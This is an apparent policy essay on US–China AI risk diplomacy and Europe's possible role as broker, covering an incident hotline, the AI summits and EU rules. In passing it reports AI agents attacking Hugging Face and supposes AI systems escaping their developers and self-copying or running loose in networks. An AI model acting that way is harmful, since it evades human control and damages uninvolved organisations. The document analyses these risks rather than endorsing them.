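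When the warning comes, Beijing should lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 50 to about 11 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.45). This is the benefit Bessent has in mind when he talks of preventing a misunderstanding. The warning is believable because an attacker would usually lose something by sending it. An assurance sent after the victim had found the damage would be much less convincing.

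But if a channel exists and no warning comes, Beijing should raise its estimate of the probability of an attack to about 82 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.55).

Washington might also be silent because it does not yet know about an accident. Companies usually notice such failures first, and may investigate for days before telling anyone. If Washington would send a timely warning in only 20 per cent of accidents, a warning lowers the probability of an attack only to 33 per cent, and silence leaves it at 53 per cent. Beijing then learns very little from the channel. If Beijing wrongly believes that Washington hears of accidents promptly, it will read an innocent silence as a sign of attack, and the channel will make matters worse.

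The US–China channel needs rules that make companies report to their own governments quickly. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would require both governments to regulate their own companies, which Trump has resisted. The Soviet Union and the United States did not face this problem with their hotline, because each government controlled its own missiles.

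### A hotline before the disaster

Optimists point out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for it. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel before AI has caused a comparable emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend going further by creating a standing body for AI risks. They cite an agreement on safety at sea that American and Chinese officers have used since 1998 to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. In their view, such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

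That precedent is less comforting than they suggest. China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. China could have talked on both occasions but refused in order to show displeasure, and it could do so again during an AI incident.

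Sceptics have plenty of recent evidence. Days before an internet conference in Wuzhen in early November, Washington told federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine countries. China News Service reports that Mao objected to "closed and exclusive" groups.

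Bessent sees no contradiction between the two policies. When he announced the military pledge in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He added that competition would not affect the pledge.

Rivals can build a hotline while they race, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1963. Both went on building missiles, but the hotline was still worth having. An expert named Teng drew the same parallel in China Daily and recommended limiting cooperation to crisis communication and shared risks such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state actors. He called this limited cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

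The sceptics are right about restraint, however. Nothing the two governments have agreed since 2024 requires either to delay a model or give up a chip. The costly measures of November 2026 were all American steps to stay ahead of China. The agreements best fit a narrower fear than that of advanced AI. Both governments seem worried that one of them could mistake an accident for an attack. Yuri Andropov described a similar danger to Averell Harriman in 1983 as a common foe.

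### No visible European broker

The May 2024 talks took place in Switzerland, but no European government appears in either side's published account of the agreements reached since. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their officials negotiated directly in New York, so the two governments did not need anyone else to carry messages or provide a venue.

Outsiders took part in less official ways. Yuyuan Tantian mentions unofficial dialogues among experts and unnamed third-party organisations that shuttle between the two countries. It also reports a conversation with Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could build trust with China first if the federal government moved slowly. A European government may have helped in private, as Oman did with Iran in 2012, but none has said so, and neither Washington nor Beijing has credited one.

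## Europe as host and outsider in AI diplomacy, 2023–2026

Britain brought American and Chinese officials together to discuss AI six months before the two governments held their own talks. France also brought them together in 2025, and Switzerland plans to do so in June 2027. None of these hosts shuttled between the rivals as Schmidt did in 1980. But a host chooses the guests and usually drafts the text, so it can act as a formulator without carrying messages.

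### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He invited China over the objections of some in his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss. The United States had tightened its controls on chip sales to China two weeks before the summit, but Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, still came and shared the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary.

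Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

Britain got both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration by asking for very little. The declaration sets no limits, provides for no inspections and leaves out military AI. Sunak kept the most sensitive subject, testing new models before release, for a smaller meeting on the second day, where a group of governments reached an agreement with leading AI companies. China took no part. Chinese officials could therefore acknowledge a danger without opening Chinese models to foreigners, and American officials could meet with them without discussing how American models were tested.

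The Bletchley Declaration required nothing of its signatories, so it is weak evidence that either the American or the Chinese government feared an AI catastrophe. Two weeks later, at their summit in California, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Bletchley may have made that easier, but American and Chinese officials had been preparing the summit for months without British help.

### Paris, February 2025

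South Korea and Britain hosted a smaller summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU promised to set up AI safety institutes and link them in a network (Torchio, *The Paris Summit*, 2025). China attended but did not join the pledge, although two Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. Chinese officials were willing to discuss AI, and had done so with the Americans in Geneva only a week before, but they probably saw little reason to join a network made up of the United States and its friends.

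President Emmanuel Macron held the next full summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi as co-chair. Macron dropped "safety" from the title and called the event the AI Action Summit. The programme covered work, culture, public-interest uses of AI, trust and global governance. The day before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure. According to Torchio, the final statement contained no substantial commitments on safety, although an international group of scientists had just finished a report on the risks.

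China was among the 60 signatories of the statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN. A British spokesperson said the statement was not in the country's interest, and the British government also complained that it did not adequately address national security.

The change of government in Washington explains most of the difference between Bletchley and Paris. Trump had been back in office for three weeks, and his vice-president, JD Vance, used the Paris summit to attack excessive regulation. But Macron's choices also mattered. His draft referred to the UN, which put off the Americans but appealed to China, because Beijing had long wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI.

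A year later, in New Delhi, the Trump administration signed a summit declaration alongside China, which shows that it had no fixed objection to doing so. That declaration was voluntary and very general. A host can usually get both signatures by removing whatever either side dislikes, though the remaining text may not be worth much. Britain's result was more impressive because its declaration kept the word "catastrophic".

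### Von der Leyen and the call to slow down

In a speech on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a position on the dispute that Dario Amodei's essay had started. She warned that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models able to improve themselves were a growing danger. She wanted Europe to help "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*).

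Von der Leyen adopted Amodei's phrase, and with it a cause that Trump and Beijing had both rejected two days earlier. That was an odd way to start if she hoped to broker between them.

The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring together the main frontier laboratories and discuss how Europe could support their efforts. The Commission also promises more work with "like-minded partners" on testing, verification and early warning, and in her speech the Commission president named Canada and Britain. She proposed no meeting between American and Chinese officials, so she probably did not have brokering in mind.

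Critics doubted that the Commission would act on its warning. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that she was praising guardrails while working with the technology industry to weaken the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed her directness but saw no credible answer to what Europe would do if a company could not show that its system would stay under human control. A slowdown would also hurt Europe less than the United States or China, because Europe has few frontier developers. Her endorsement is therefore poor evidence of how much Europeans fear AI, by the test that William Casey applied to Soviet precautions in 1984.

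### The call at the United Nations

On 22 September the Dutch government published a call for control of frontier AI, signed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and by the Commission. The signatories included Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, and the leaders of Norway, Finland, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they had three main demands:

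- Companies would have to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them.
- Governments would agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members would consider creating an international body to set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed. Among the EU countries that did not, France's absence mattered most, because it had hosted the Paris summit and is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models.

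Two days later Trump met Xi at the White House, and they agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel but not to testing rules or an international body. The economist Alicia García Herrero wrote that the European appeals had been ignored. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026), "N-2" stands for every country except the two that matter.

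Britain's absence from the list may have been deliberate. That week Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. A broker has some reason not to sign demands that one or both rivals reject. But Britain had also refused to sign in Paris, when it had no such ambition, so Burnham may instead have wanted to stay close to Washington.

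### Dublin and the American alliance

EU leaders had their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that they talked mainly about catching up. Von der Leyen described plans for seven large computing centres, or "gigafactories", costing about €30 billion in total, and estimated that Europe's wider technological ambitions would cost at least €500 billion. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said they would return to the issue in February 2027.

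Ukraine took up much of the Dublin meeting, which came a day after American envoys met the Ukrainian president. Global Times' *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026) mocked the leaders for putting AI aside and ending without a concluding document. The Chinese newspaper argued that the war was hurting Europeans now, while AI would not hurt them for another 10 to 20 years. That estimate is doubtful only four months after the attack on Hugging Face, but the argument may well describe how politicians set their priorities. The leaders named a European team for the Ukraine peace negotiations but created nothing similar for AI.

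The EU also has to decide how closely to follow the United States. By July 2026 it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs AI depends on. The French journalist Romaric Godin argued that by joining, the EU had accepted its place on Washington's technological periphery (Godin 2026, *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*).

In November Washington tried to turn the alliance into a broader economic security pact and wanted members to endorse it in San Francisco on the 15th. *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reports that some EU governments resisted because they found the definitions vague, disliked the American use of "superintelligence" and feared losing the freedom to set their own rules. Beijing had also declined in September to adopt the term. A broker needs the independence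 from Washington that these European governments were defending, but they were doing so as members of an alliance that excludes China.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland, which was one of the neutral brokers at Helsinki and belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, will host the fifth international AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" when he offered to host it, according to Swissinfo (2026). Katharina Frey, an adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, told ThePrint that the name "Geneva AI Summit" suited the country's neutrality.

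The official plans for the Geneva summit look more like Paris than Bletchley. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities, neither of which mentions catastrophe: using AI for prosperity and making its use safe and responsible. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of preparations. Preliminary events are open to governments, companies and researchers. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the budget at about six million francs.

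The Swiss government has also said that it wants developing countries to take part fully. Albert Rösti, a government minister, raised this in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that promotes human rights on the internet and that Switzerland chairs in 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. Beijing may like the call for full participation but resent the warning, so even Switzerland is not neutral on every AI issue.

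Some Swiss politicians want the summit to achieve more. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, argues that Geneva should become the place where the world negotiates rules for the most dangerous AI, as Basel is for large banks. He also wants a Swiss institute to test models independently, because developers now largely check their own. Members of all the parliamentary groups have backed motions along these lines, and the government, after some hesitation, supports them.

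The Basel comparison is useful but less encouraging than Andrey suggests. Central bankers founded the Basel committee in 1974, after a West German bank failed and left foreign banks with losses. The founders came from a small group of rich countries that already worked together, and China joined only in 2009. They could also measure a bank's capital, whereas nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

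### What would correspond to being the battlefield

In the Cold War, Europeans could show on a map where the bombs would fall, but it's much harder to say why an AI disaster would hurt them more than anyone else.

An AI system that escaped its developers could copy itself to computers anywhere, and travellers would carry an engineered disease across borders. Distance from the laboratory would protect nobody, and the United States and China would suffer with everyone else. In 1954, by contrast, Churchill could tell Eisenhower about a danger that the Americans did not yet face to the same degree. On this argument, a European who warns Washington about AI has no such special knowledge, and no better claim to act as broker than a Brazilian or an Indian.

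The argument is strong for the worst disasters, such as human extinction or a global pandemic. It is weaker for most of the harm that AI might do, because that harm would be far less severe and would fall hardest on countries that are badly defended or depend on other people's systems.

Europe depends heavily on foreign AI models. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Euronews published an opinion article about the lesson for Europe, titled *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026). Elina Valtonen, the Finnish foreign minister, compared computing power to the emergency supplies that Finland keeps in case of a crisis. She argued in *AI and a Case for European Confidence* that a country should know who controls anything it cannot function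 without, and what happens if it loses access.

If European hospitals and power companies come to rely on American models, an American decision to withdraw them could do serious damage even if AI itself caused no disaster. But this dependence gives Europeans a much weaker reason to broker than the prospect of becoming a nuclear battlefield did. It gives them a motive to build their own systems and to avoid offending Washington. They might even fear a US–China agreement to restrict powerful models, if it cut off their access too.

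Cyberattacks are a better parallel because they can hit countries that have no part in the conflict. In June 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread through company networks and disabled the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. The malware also badly hurt Merck, an American drug company, so Europe is not the only region exposed to such attacks. AI agents could cause similar damage without anyone choosing a target. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is based in New York but has French founders and a large office in Paris.

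The third reply is that Europeans would suffer from decisions they had no part in. West Germany had to consent to the Pershing II missiles, but no European government has to consent before a laboratory in California or Hangzhou trains a new model. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is also bilateral. If runaway American AI agents entered both Chinese and German networks, Washington would have a procedure for warning Beijing, but nothing in the published texts would oblige either government to tell Berlin.

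Europe's lack of a say might matter even if a disaster would hurt everyone equally. Suppose the AI race carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster in which the United States, China and Europe would each lose 100 units. Each then has an expected loss of 2. If the United States and China each expect to gain 3 from racing, they have a net expected gain of 1 and carry on. If Europe, which mostly buys the results, expects to gain only 1, it has a net expected loss of 1. Europe could therefore have good reason to want restraint while the two powers that decide do not.

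Von der Leyen's optimism weakens this argument. In the same speech, she said Europeans could be the ones "to draw the greatest value" from frontier AI without developing it. If she is right, and Europe also gains 3 or more, it has as much reason as the United States and China to let the race continue. If she is wrong, the calculation applies equally to most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, which may be just as exposed, with less money to protect themselves.

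Europe's lack of a special stake could even help it as a broker. A broker that stands to lose no more than the rivals can wait more easily and has less reason to exaggerate their fears. But it also has less reason to persist through stalled talks, as Macmillan did for four years.

### What a European broker could offer

Europe's simplest asset is its ability to bring people together. At Bletchley, the British government got both the United States and China to endorse a warning about AI, and Geneva hosted the two countries' first official talks on the subject. A summit gives officials a reason to meet when direct relations are bad. A leader who has publicly mocked the danger can also discuss it there without appearing to ask the other side for talks.

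European officials could also offer wording that already exists. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice, which many American developers have signed, sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. A company has two days to report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days if someone has died.

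Washington and Beijing have not yet published such rules for their own channel. A European draft would save them time, and deadlines like these would help a government learn of an accident early enough to send a warning. As at Helsinki, both sides could judge the text for themselves.

The EU rules also apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, whether it is American or Chinese, so Brussels could in principle learn about incidents involving both countries' models. But no Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories, the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, and companies that dislike the rules can keep a model out of Europe. Companies would also tell Brussels less if they expected it to pass their reports to a foreign government.

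Some proposals go further and suggest a process modelled on Helsinki, in which many countries would negotiate over several linked subjects. One group might deal with incidents and testing, another with chips and trade, and a third with access to AI for countries that do not build it. China could, for example, agree to tighter limits on releasing dangerous models in return for relief from some American export controls. Regular follow-up meetings would let governments raise broken promises, as they did after 1975.

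Washington and Beijing do not need European votes for a deal on AI, whereas the neutral states at Helsinki had a veto. The main dispute over AI is also between the two powers themselves, which was not the case at Helsinki.

The Netherlands may have more leverage than any other European country. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it sell one to China. Export controls on chipmaking equipment, which Amodei wants, work much better if the Dutch cooperate. Dutch cooperation is the closest present equivalent to the German consent that Washington needed for its missiles.

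The Dutch would find it difficult to use ASML's sales as leverage. The company's machines contain American parts, so Washington has legal means to block sales that the Dutch might want to allow. The Dutch could refuse to add new restrictions, but that would anger their main ally to help China, with which the EU has its own disputes. Protests at home strengthened Schmidt's position, but the Dutch government faces no comparable protests demanding that ASML sell more machines to China.

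### Why the two powers may not want one

Europe has little computing power of its own. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing capacity in the AI supercomputers it tracked, China 15 per cent and everyone else about a tenth. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) reports that the EU still lacks the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models it needs to compete on equal terms. García Herrero concludes that rules without leverage amount to "a customs regime for other people's technology".

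A broker can carry messages without matching the power of either side, as Algeria did between Washington and Tehran in 1980. But a broker that wants to check whether a laboratory has kept a promise must understand the most advanced models. Nicole Lemke of interface, a technology policy think tank, told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier, including the ability to evaluate models, builds on itself. Britain is better placed than the EU to do such checks, because its AI Security Institute has tested leading American models since soon after the Bletchley summit. Optimists hope that Europe, Canada, Japan and others could pool enough computing power to build frontier models together, but this would take years and much more money.

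Alliance with the United States does not by itself disqualify Europeans as brokers, since Macmillan and Schmidt were American allies too. But both men had some influence in Washington, and there is little sign of European influence over Trump's AI policy. His administration rejected Macron's text in 2025, and nothing in the September agreement with Xi reflects the demands that the 21 countries published that week. Beijing may see Europe as an ally that follows American policy but cannot change it.

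Europe also has its own quarrels with China. In the *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) put the EU's trade deficit with China at €1 billion a day and promised to use all the tools at her disposal to reduce it. She added that the EU depends on China for more than 80 per cent of many critical raw materials. Europeans could use access to their market as leverage, but they will probably want to use it for factory jobs before AI safety.

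A group of former leaders, technologists and intellectuals who met in Venice in 2023 reached a similar judgment, according to Gardels in *Europe Can Moderate The U.S.-China Conflict*. They thought Europe could not successfully mediate between the United States and China but could "moderate" tensions, because China needed the European market and did not want to be cut off from the whole West. They also considered Europe too fragmented to act as one power, a view supported by the fact that 19 EU members did not join the UN statement of September 2026. A single government can still broker, as Schmidt did without asking for a mandate, but Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether to listen to Berlin, Paris, Brussels, London or Bern.

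The most serious obstacle to European brokering is that the United States and China already talk to each other, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cuban missile crisis. Europeans could become more useful if the trade truce collapsed and Beijing cancelled meetings, as it did in 2022. The Geneva summit might then be one of the few places where American and Chinese officials could still meet without either side having invited the other.

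Until then, Burnham and the Swiss will have to find subjects that Trump and Xi are unlikely to raise themselves. Warnings to third countries are an obvious one. Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to bring up a German power company or a Danish shipping line that their AI agents might hit by accident. A rule that whoever detects a runaway system must tell every affected government would place little burden on both powers and would not freeze either country's position in the race.
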